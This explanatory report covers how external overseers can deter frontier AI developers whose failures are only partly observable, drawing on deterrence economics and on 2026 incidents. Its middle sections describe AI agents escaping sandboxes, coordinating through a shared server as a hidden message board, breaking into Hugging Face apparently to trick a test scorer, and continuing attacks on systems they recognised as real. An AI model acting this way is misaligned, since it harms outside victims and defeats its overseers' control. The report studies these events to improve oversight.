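# How external overseers can influence AI developers whose failures are only partly observable

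## Who oversees frontier AI developers from outside, and what can they see?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art. The developers' external overseers are the people and bodies that have some power over these companies but are outside their management. They include board committees, trusts, regulators, courts and independent evaluators. A director who does not work for the company therefore qualifies.

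Much of what these overseers would like to check happens during internal deployment, when a company uses its own models for its own work, often before or without a public release. When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use produces no such signals. Internal models also often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public versions. An internal research agent, unlike a customer's chatbot, may be able to change experimental code or start a training run. Specialists know little more about internal deployment than other outsiders do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing it, acknowledges a significant information gap about companies' practices.

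Developers publish rules for themselves. A safety framework sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, the company paused some work on its Astra model in 2026 when the model approached the framework's "critical" level for cyber capability. A safety case is narrower. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that one system is safe enough for one stated use. For example, a developer might argue that an agent can edit code unsupervised because it has no route to the internet, and attach results from tests in which the agent looked for one.

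An evaluation measures some property of a model or of the company that runs it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the practice: researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. An audit is an independent party's check of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, using evidence that the public does not have. People often use the two words interchangeably, but they differ in the access they require. An evaluator can find out that a model writes working malware, but finding out whether the filter meant to catch that malware was running on a given day requires an auditor's access.

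### Who holds which power

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build from the ability to check and the authority to stop. Different parties hold these at frontier developers. According to the paper, outsiders at most of the companies can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

OpenAI is a partial exception. It is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, whose board has a Safety and Security Committee that can require safety measures, including halting a release. OpenAI confirmed this authority in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) when it restructured. The committee can use this authority even when a release is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay.

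Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect one of five directors at first, later two, and eventually three, which is a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees can also remove directors, and Anthropic says it designed the arrangement to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. On this description, the trust acts through its choice of directors. It can replace directors who fail to stop a release, but that is slower than stopping the release itself.

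Regulators and attorneys general get their powers from statute. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a company that does not comply (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

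An insurer can charge a careless developer more, refuse to cover it, or exclude AI-related harm from its policy, but it cannot give the developer orders. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers already exclude such harm. How much this encourages developers to be careful depends in part on whether they could pay for the damage they cause. A company that expects to go bankrupt before it pays a large award has less to insure against. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats this "judgment-proofness" as one of the distortions that insurers might or might not correct.

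| Overseer | Power | What triggers it | What reaches it without the company's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit board or committee (OpenAI's SSC) | Veto: it can halt a release | Its own judgment | What management puts before the company's board |
| Trust that elects directors (Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust) | Dismissal: it elects and removes directors | An election, or the trustees' loss of confidence in a director | Little directly; the directors it elects see what the board sees |
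| Regulator | Fine, and the right to demand reports | A missing report, or a breach of the law or of the company's published framework | Reports that the law compels and the company writes; tips from employees |
| Attorney general or court | Suit: penalties and binding orders | A suspected breach; for a court, a case that somebody brings | Public information; documents that a subpoena or court order extracts |
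| Independent evaluator | Publication, as far as its contract allows | The company's invitation | Released models and published documents |
| Insurer | Price: the premium, the exclusions, a refusal | An application, a renewal or a claim | Past claims and the public record |

The last column is weak because most of the information in it comes from the company's own account of itself. The SSC's chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever safety information the board receives. This access is generous, but it does not cover problems that management never brings to the board. California's attorney general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring while "expressly and solely relying" on information that OpenAI had asserted was accurate. Under SB 53, the state receives summaries of internal risk assessments without the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper find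 no mechanism in the law for checking that a summary is true. Evaluators are in an even weaker position because no law requires developers to give them access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem in a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let officials demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but only from companies they know the law covers. When a company uses a system only internally, officials lack the information they need to tell whether the law covers that company. New York's RAISE Act partly addresses this with a register of large developers, but the register will name companies without listing the systems they run internally.

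In practice, overseers tend to act after a problem has become visible. For example, fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI after the public learned that its AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### How a failure drops out of sight

A failure is visible if an overseer learns of it and can attribute it to the developer. Most failures are not visible at first, and an invented example shows the points at which they can go unnoticed or unattributed.

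Suppose a developer lets an AI agent clean up its code overnight. One night the agent finds a password in a configuration file and uses it to open a customer database it isn't permitted to read. It then finishes the cleanup and reports success, and nobody knows about the failure.

Next, someone inside the company has to notice the failure, which involves both seeing the signal and recognising what it is. The agent's actions may be recorded in a maintenance log that no one reads, or an engineer may see the odd traffic and take it for a badly configured script. This can happen even at a well-staffed company. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

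Suppose the engineer does recognise it. She still has to escalate it, and there is a launch in a week. She tells her team lead, they change the password and close the ticket as a routine bug, and nobody whose job includes talking to regulators hears of it.

If the ticket is escalated, the company still has to decide whether to disclose it. Its lawyers may conclude that this was no "critical safety incident" under the statute because no data left the company, and they may well be right. If the company does disclose something, the public version may be a single sentence about a credential-handling issue.

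Finally, an outsider has to be able to verify the company's account. An overseer with no access to the logs may know that there was a failure but must rely on the company to learn its size. The overseer cannot tell whether the agent opened one customer record or a million, or whether it had done the same thing on forty earlier nights.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 failures of this kind occur. Staff notice 70 and report half of those (35) to managers, and the company discloses 40 per cent of the reported failures (14). The detection probability, meaning the chance that an overseer notices a failure and traces it to the developer, is then 14 per cent. If outsiders can check the company's account in half of the disclosed cases, they have solid knowledge of seven of the 100 failures.

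If a legislature passed a disclosure law and every company obeyed it perfectly, the detection probability would rise from 14 to 35 per cent. That would be a big improvement, but the other 65 per cent of failures would stay hidden because the managers who must report them don't know about them. A duty to disclose doesn't uncover failures recorded in logs that nobody has read, and it may make managers slightly less keen to have those logs read.

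The example leaves out failures that hurt somebody outside the company, which the victim can notice and report without the developer's help. Hugging Face did this in July 2026, before OpenAI had realised that its agents were responsible. The probability of detection is therefore likely to vary widely between kinds of failure, and it is close to the lowest for the agent that quietly reads a database inside the company.

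### When the safety work itself is hidden

An overseer may be unable to see the quality of a developer's safety work, even if every failure becomes public. Suppose two developers have identical public records, with no incidents in the past year. One employs people who read its agents' logs every morning and have stopped several runs that were going wrong. The other copied the same promises into its safety framework but doesn't read its agents' logs, and has avoided incidents by luck.

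OpenAI had stressed the importance of watching its internally deployed systems, and it ran software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Not For Private Gain reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, the company acknowledged that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Outsiders learned of the gap afterward, from OpenAI's own account.

"Partly observable" means that overseers see only some of the failures, and that they see safety work only through its results or the company's description of it. Brundage and colleagues point out that this affects competition, because a less cautious developer can make claims similar to a responsible one's while spending less on real precautions.

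### Why states supervise industries that know more than they do

Economists would call this a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf, but the agent knows more and may want something different. ("Agent" here does not mean an AI agent.) Rosenbacke and colleagues find several layers of these relationships in AI, with society relying on governments, governments on developers, and boards on executives.

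Moral hazard arises when the principal cannot observe what the agent does, so the agent can take less care than it promised while somebody else bears some of the cost. An insured driver, for example, may stop locking the car. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), which applies the same terms to AI systems themselves, distinguishes moral hazard from adverse selection, where the principal lacks information about the agent before handing over the task.

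States faced these problems long before AI. They usually regulate by writing rules and punishing those who break them, which requires officials to know in advance what to forbid and to detect violations. Both are hard when the company understands the technology far better than the officials do.

The usual form of outside oversight is supervision, which Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes as combining powers to gather non-public information outside any formal investigation with discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview employees at every level, review new products before they reach the market and require changes when a pattern worries them. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection work similarly. In contrast to AI, Kwon and Casper note, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission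 keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they begin testing.

This suits partly observable conduct because an inspector who reads the maintenance logs does not depend on an engineer to escalate a problem or on lawyers to disclose it. She also sees the safety work on days when nothing goes wrong. Kwon and Casper argue that incident reports and whistleblowers reveal problems but do not show the regulator normal operations, the baseline it needs to recognize a worrying deviation. Bennett adds in an essay that periodic inspections and standard reports are not enough in a fast-moving industry, which needs supervisors who follow individual companies continuously.

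A supervisor's discretion matters as much as her access to information. She can question a company on a mere suspicion, whereas a prosecutor would need a case. She can start with informal guidance and issue an order only if the company ignores it. A company that expects lighter treatment for candour also has some reason to volunteer information.

For AI, Wills proposes that the law forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. That would ease the circular problem in the federal bill, because the company would have a duty to come forward. No overseer in the table has both parts of the supervision Wills describes. The SSC formally comes closest, with its veto and its access to board papers, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated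 to helping them oversee the company.

Wills acknowledges that supervision has drawbacks. Officials may defer to an industry that can pay them several times their salary, use their discretion arbitrarily, or hold back useful products, and an agency that holds AI companies' secrets is an obvious target for hackers. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other form of regulation can achieve the objective and the objective outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets both conditions.

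A supervisor may also see the problem and still do too little. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss regulator FINMA, which voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers over it, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

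## How did the serious incidents of 2026 come to light?

The agent that read a customer database overnight was an invented example, but in 2026 AI agents from several frontier developers did enter computer systems without permission. Enough dates are public to work out how long many of these failures stayed hidden and who noticed them first.

The best-documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two long reports on it came out on August 26. OpenAI wrote one. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another outside group.

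### From the first note to the attack

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them away from each other and usually off the internet. But the agents shared one service, an internal server for downloading software packages. On May 12, an agent that was missing a file for its task left a note on this server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

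By May 26 agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. This was about two weeks after the first note and more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

On June 26 agents gained administrator rights on the server. The next day a security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning inside the research network. The responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and saw that agents in the test were using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

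The agents' activity continued, and late on July 4 its volume brought the server down. Responders investigating the outage on July 5 found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weak points they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware at that time of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. Responders had identified the board on June 27, but the information had not reached the people who could have decided to keep the evaluations switched off.

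On July 8 agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on it, and by July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11. As far as METR could tell, they were trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Over the next two days they ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

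### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring software. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack by an autonomous AI system and mentions a report to law enforcement. The company did not know whose model it was, so the failure was only partly visible to the authorities, who knew that AI agents had broken in but could not attribute the attack to a developer.

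OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On July 19 one of OpenAI's security tools flagged odd activity on the company's research servers, which agents were by then attacking too. Responders began shutting down the evaluation. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's server. On July 21 OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

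Not For Private Gain stresses that OpenAI realised what had happened only after Hugging Face published its disclosure. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI noticed well after the threat was over. This order of events is right, but according to OpenAI, its own tool raised the July 19 alert, which at first had no apparent link to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigation helped OpenAI recognise what it had found. Hugging Face already had OpenAI's server name, so it might eventually have made the connection by itself.

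The two August reports agree on the dates they both cover. METR dates the new message board to July 8, the start of the attack to July 11 and the decline in activity to July 12 and 13. It dates the launch of the ExploitGym runs to July 7 in one place and July 8 in another. Hugging Face separately describes an attack over a weekend, which fits METR's dates because July 11 was a Saturday.

There is no such check for May and June. METR excluded the earlier incidents in training from its investigation, nearly all the transcripts it read date from July 7 or later, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI is the only source for the dates of May 12, May 26 and June 27, and for the dates of the server crash and the repair. It has little reason to invent these dates, since they make the company look worse. But it chose which early signals to describe, and an outsider cannot tell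 whether there were others.

OpenAI explains the attack as an unintended by-product of models trying to solve their tests. An internal research prototype that the company never meant to release carried out most of it. The tests ran without the usual safeguards because they were meant to measure the models' full capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies several missed warnings. About these, OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, but concedes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

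This is a reasonable defence for May, when agents were mostly swapping notes about missing files. It is weaker for early July, when evaluations resumed two days after responders had found an administrator-level takeover of the server. OpenAI had blocked the flaws it knew about, and the agents got out through a previously unknown one. Not For Private Gain calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable. "Avoidable" seems fair, because a longer pause to find out why the agents were working together would probably have prevented it.

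OpenAI deserves credit for acting quickly once it understood the situation. It informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive accepts that there was no malicious intent. The earlier history took longer to come out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first public mention of the message board to an August 5 talk by OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference, 85 days after the first note.

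### Breaches that no victim had reported

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search and stopped all cyber evaluations on July 23. They reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which the company's model, Claude, could have reached the internet, and by July 24 they had identified three break-ins at real organisations, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the victims on July 27 and published its account on July 30. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

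In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, it published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The registry's security software removed the package after about an hour, but nobody seems to have traced it to Anthropic.

Anthropic attributes the breaches to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did. The company considers this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly in the setup around the model. This explains how Claude reached real systems, but it explains less well why an older model, Opus 4.7, continued its attack in four runs after identifying the target as real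 in its written reasoning. Anthropic reported those runs itself, and its disclosure as a whole was more voluntary than OpenAI's, since no victim had complained and no investigator was close to finding the breaches.

Two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also broken into a real website during a test. The fictional target shared a name with a real domain, and the test environment again had an internet connection it should not have had. The timing suggests that Anthropic's discovery led to this one, although neither company says so.

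OpenAI (2026) disclosed the website break-in on August 4, together with a case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On July 25, AISI had started a cyber evaluation in which agents could use the internet to fetch tools. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another developer's models. The OpenAI events were fairly minor. For example, the model reused an access token that the other developer's agent had left exposed, and it made a server in the test environment reachable from the internet. AISI told OpenAI six days after detecting the activity.

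The Australian government also learned of a breach only months after it happened. On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines worked around access controls on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the agent opened non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server. OpenAI discovered this in August, during a wider review of its agents' behaviour that it had begun partly because of Hugging Face.

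OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident on September 10 in an email to the public mailbox of Services Australia, the agency concerned, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The agency took five days to alert the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles the government's cyber security. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on September 23 and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

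The damage appears to have been small. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent opened patient records. The company said its models were looking up answers to questions about Australia during an internal evaluation and "took actions we did not intend".

Less is known about the incidents at Meta and Google. *Not For Private Gain* mentions that Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, after someone accidentally left the models outside a sandbox. Google confirmed an incident after a press report. Without dates, the delay can't be calculated for either case.

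### How long the failures stayed hidden

The figures in brackets are the number of days from the start of the event. Where only the month is public, they are the shortest and longest possible delays.

| Incident | Date of event | Date the developer knew | Date disclosed | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board | From May 12 | About May 26, one internal team (14 days) | August 5 (85 days) | OpenAI staff |
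| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 (9 days) | July 16 by Hugging Face (5 days); July 21 by OpenAI (10 days) | Hugging Face, the victim |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | June 18 | August, day unknown (44–74 days) | September 10 to the government (84 days); September 23 to the public (97 days) | OpenAI, in a later review |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Earliest in April, day unknown; other dates unknown | July 24 (85–114 days for the earliest) | July 30 (91–120 days for the earliest) | Anthropic, in a later review |
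| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Unknown | July 29 | August 4 | Irregular, an outside tester |
| OpenAI model in AISI's test | July 25–28 | August 3 (up to 9 days) | August 4 (up to 10 days) | AISI, an outside tester |
| Meta's case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google's case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; Google confirmed it after a press report | Unknown |

When we know who noticed an incident first, it was a victim, an outside tester or the company itself. No board, regulator or court appears in the last column. AISI is a government body, but it noticed because it was running the test, and it had no comparable view of what OpenAI's agents were doing on OpenAI's own servers.

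People who were monitoring their own systems at the time discovered incidents fastest. AISI took at most three days, and Hugging Face detected and announced the attack within five days of its start. The two later reviews found break-ins that were at least six and twelve weeks old. OpenAI's internal team was also fairly quick, but its discovery of the message board in May did not lead the company to stop what the agents were doing.

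Victims often failed to notice the incidents themselves. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not, and Services Australia apparently learned of the Medicare access from OpenAI's email. Even Hugging Face, a technology company with AI-assisted monitoring, could not tell whose agents they were. Four cases are far too few to estimate the probability of detection, but they are a reason to doubt that harm to outsiders will usually bring a failure to light.

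Some discoveries also led to others. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's review, which probably led to Irregular's report, and the Hugging Face affair helped prompt the review that uncovered the Medicare access. The cluster of disclosures between July and September is therefore weak evidence about whether incidents had become more frequent. Companies had started to look for incidents, and some of those they found dated from the spring.

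In the Medicare case, a disclosure deadline could have shortened only the period between OpenAI learning of the access and telling the government, which lasted between 10 and 40 days. Before that, OpenAI did not know about the access for at least 44 days, so a duty to report could not have helped. The Australian government was responsible for the further 13 days between OpenAI's email and Albanese's announcement.

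### The failures that nobody has found

The table can include only incidents that somebody discovered and made public. This makes the delays look shorter than they are, because failures that are still hidden are left out. If an agent broke into a company in May and nobody had noticed by October, that incident would already have been hidden longer than any in the table.

The full number appears to be larger. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Some of these may be much milder than a break-in. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that at least some staff were not completely surprised by the events of the summer.

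Anthropic's review is unusual because it reports the total number of runs examined. The three breaches took place in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. This rate assumes that the review caught every case, and it applies only to Anthropic's cyber evaluations. It does not apply to OpenAI's agents, which could help each other through a shared server, or to agents that do everyday work inside a company with wider permissions. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. Logs would give overseers more such rates, but they would include only the incidents that somebody noticed.

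## When does the threat of punishment for visible failures make a developer careful?

Most of the overseers described so far act after a failure has become visible, so they can influence a developer beforehand only through the threat of punishment. A developer that expects to be punished for its failures has a reason to prevent them. But many of the failures of 2026 stayed hidden for weeks or months, and a developer deciding how much to spend on safety can consider that the next one may stay hidden too.

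Economists usually analyse such decisions with a model from the study of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to do better from it than from spending his time in another way. His choice then depends on factors such as the chance of conviction, the punishment and what he could earn honestly, and the model needs no special theory of criminal character. The same reasoning fits a company's spending on safety, although a careless company usually doesn't intend harm and may never cause any.

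### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a developer can spend c dollars a year on care, for example on people who read its agents' logs. Care lowers the yearly chance of a serious failure by d. If a failure happens, overseers detect it with probability q and then impose a penalty F. In any given year, care prevents a failure with probability d, and that failure would have led to a penalty with probability q. Care therefore saves the developer an expected q × d × F a year, and it pays if

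q × d × F ≥ c

Suppose, for illustration, that care costs $200 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious failure from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, so d is 0.02. If overseers detect a quarter of failures, the penalty has to be at least $40 billion, which is $200 million / (0.25 × 0.02). At $40 billion, a careless developer expects to pay $300 million a year in penalties (0.03 × 0.25 × $40 billion). This is the same total as for a careful developer, which expects to pay $100 million in penalties and $200 million for care.

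A $40 billion penalty is far larger than any under current AI statutes, but it can be proportionate to the harm. Suppose a failure does $10 billion of damage. Care then prevents an expected $200 million of damage a year, equal to its cost. If courts made the developer pay only for the damage, they would collect $10 billion in a quarter of cases, and being careful would save the developer only $50 million a year on average. Because overseers detect only one failure in four, the penalty for a detected failure has to be four times the damage to cover the cost of care.

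The required penalty falls as detection improves. In the earlier invented example of the agent in the customer database, overseers detected 14 per cent of failures, and full compliance with a disclosure law raised this to 35 per cent.

| What overseers detect | Probability | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| A failure, without a disclosure law | 0.14 | $71 billion |
| A failure, in the main example | 0.25 | $40 billion |
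| A failure, with a disclosure law | 0.35 | $29 billion |
| A failure, with perfect detection | 1 | $10 billion |
| Lack of care, whether or not anything fails | 0.5 | $400 million |

The last row is for an inspector who visits the developer and, if it is careless, has a 50% chance each year of finding out. The penalty she needs is a hundred times smaller than in the main example. She is twice as likely to detect what she is looking for, and the remaining factor of fifty comes from d. A careless developer's carelessness is there to be found every year, but it causes an additional failure only once in fifty years on average.

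Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, find that punishing a dangerous act and punishing the harm it causes deter equally well in a simple model with risk-neutral offenders. A $400 million penalty for carelessness and a $40 billion penalty for failure give our developer the same incentive, as long as it can pay both and expects both to be enforced.

A risk-neutral developer treats a one-in-four chance of losing $40 billion like a certain loss of $10 billion. The threat of a huge, unlikely penalty would weigh more heavily on a developer that disliked risk, and less on one that liked it. Becker shows that offenders who like risk respond more to a rise in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its severity. He cites data on seven serious crimes, from murder to car theft, that suggest most offenders like risk. It is unclear whether technology executives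 do too, but people who stand to gain enormously from winning a race, and to lose only their jobs if the company fails, might well behave as if they did.

The model also assumes that the developer knows the probabilities, that overseers always carry out the threat, and that a failure costs the developer nothing apart from the penalty. The last assumption is too pessimistic, because a failure can drive away customers or damage the company's own systems. If these losses came to $2 billion per failure, whether or not an overseer found out, the required penalty would fall from $40 billion to $32 billion.

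Detection costs money, while raising the penalty set in law is free. If offenders are risk neutral, an overseer can halve the probability of detection, double the penalty and get the same deterrence for less money. Becker points out that the cheapest policy would then be to catch almost nobody and punish those few extremely harshly. He thinks the savings help explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture. A legislature could likewise threaten AI developers with ruinous fines and hire hardly any inspectors, but this would run into several problems.

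### When the developer cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident for which he would owe $100,000. He will act as if he would owe only $30,000. Likewise, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely. In Shavell's basic model, injurers take less care the less they own, and below a certain level of assets they take none.

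Suppose our developer could pay at most $15 billion. Care would then save it 0.02 × 0.25 × $15 billion, or $75 million a year, so it would not spend $200 million on care, however large the legal penalty. A high market valuation does not ensure that a developer could pay more. If investors value it mainly for its future profits, a disaster serious enough to bring a $40 billion penalty might wipe out much of that value before anyone could collect.

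Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who escape detection from injurers who cannot pay, two groups that earlier writers often treated as one. A higher penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but not for an injurer's inability to pay. Overseers would have to detect two-thirds of a developer's failures to make $200 million of care worthwhile for a developer with $15 billion.

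A large enough catastrophe would go unpunished, because there would be no functioning court left to impose a penalty or no company left to pay it. The threat of a penalty therefore gives the developer no reason to prevent such failures. If they made up half of the risk that care removes, d would effectively be 0.01, and the penalty for the remaining failures would have to be $80 billion.

Courts can reduce the problem by holding a developer liable only if it was negligent, meaning that it took less care than it should have. Shavell points out that this strengthens the incentive to be careful, because a careful company then avoids liability entirely, whereas under strict liability (where it pays for any harm it causes) care only makes paying less likely. In our example, the required penalty drops from $40 billion to about $27 billion, which is still more than this developer has. The court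 would also need to find out how careful the developer had been, and much of the evidence for that would be inside the company.

Another remedy Shavell considers is a legal requirement that anyone who engages in the activity have a minimum level of assets. This shuts out some companies that ought to take part. In his example, a chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected damage is only about $100,000. A requirement to own $2 million would exclude owners who could easily afford the $100,000. Shavell (2005) returns to this drawback in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* and also examines compulsory insurance, whose effect on care depends on whether insurers can observe how careful their customers are.

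The law can also hold other parties liable, such as a parent company. This reduces risk if those parties have their own assets at stake and enough control over the injurer to change its behavior. A large investor with a say in a developer's launch decisions would meet these conditions better than one that only holds shares. Criminal penalties can deter executives when the company's financial losses would not, but Shavell notes that they are costly for society to impose.

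Finally, a regulator can require safety measures as a condition of operating. This avoids the problem of collecting money after a disaster, but its effectiveness depends on how well the regulator knows which measures to require. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcement partly by whether they act before or after the harm. This distinction matters a great deal for a developer that could cause more damage than it can pay for. A company with $15 billion can easily pay the inspector's $400 million penalty for lack of care.

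### When it pays to hide

So far q has been fixed, but a developer can lower it by deleting logs early or discussing incidents only by telephone. It can also avoid looking for old failures, which takes no effort and may not break any law.

Suppose such habits lower the detection probability from 25 to 5 per cent. With a $40 billion penalty, a careless developer that hides its failures expects to pay 0.03 × 0.05 × $40 billion, or $60 million a year, plus the cost of hiding them. A careful and open developer pays $300 million, so carelessness with concealment is cheaper as long as the concealment costs less than $240 million a year. Doubling the penalty to $80 billion makes the problem worse, because the careless developer could then spend up to $280 million a year on concealment and still pay less than the careful and open one.

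Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that when offenders can spend money to avoid detection, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* presents a model in which the probability of detection and the fine are linked, and harsher expected punishment can reduce deterrence. Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013) model price-fixing and find that higher fines can lead cartels to hide more and, as a result, overcharge their customers more. These results are theoretical and depend on the models' assumptions. Heyes (1994) refers to extensive anecdotal evidence that companies in the United States and elsewhere have made their activities harder for environmental regulators to inspect.

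A well-known remedy is to reduce the penalty for offenders who report themselves. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) consider an offender who can either report himself and pay a reduced penalty with certainty, or keep quiet and risk the full one. A risk-neutral offender will report if the reduced penalty is no more than q × F, which is $10 billion in our main example.

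A $30 billion discount for reporting doesn't make the developer careless, because a failure still costs it an expected $10 billion if it keeps quiet and a certain $10 billion if it reports. Care has a 0.02 probability of preventing a failure each year, so it still saves the developer an expected $200 million a year. The overseer doesn't have to pay to investigate companies that have already confessed, and it may learn of a problem early enough to limit the damage. If the reduced penalty were well below $10 billion, failures would become cheaper for the developer and deterrence would weaken.

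The discount should be largest when the overseer knows least. If investigators had enough evidence to make detection 90 per cent likely, the developer would confess if the reduced fine were no more than $36 billion, so a discount of $4 billion would be enough. Kaplow and Shavell think real discounts are often too small, given how unlikely punishment is for those who stay silent.

Anthropic searched its own records in July 2026. If each break-in it detected had automatically brought a huge fine, with no discount, Anthropic would have paid heavily for acting responsibly, and its lawyers might have advised against starting the search.

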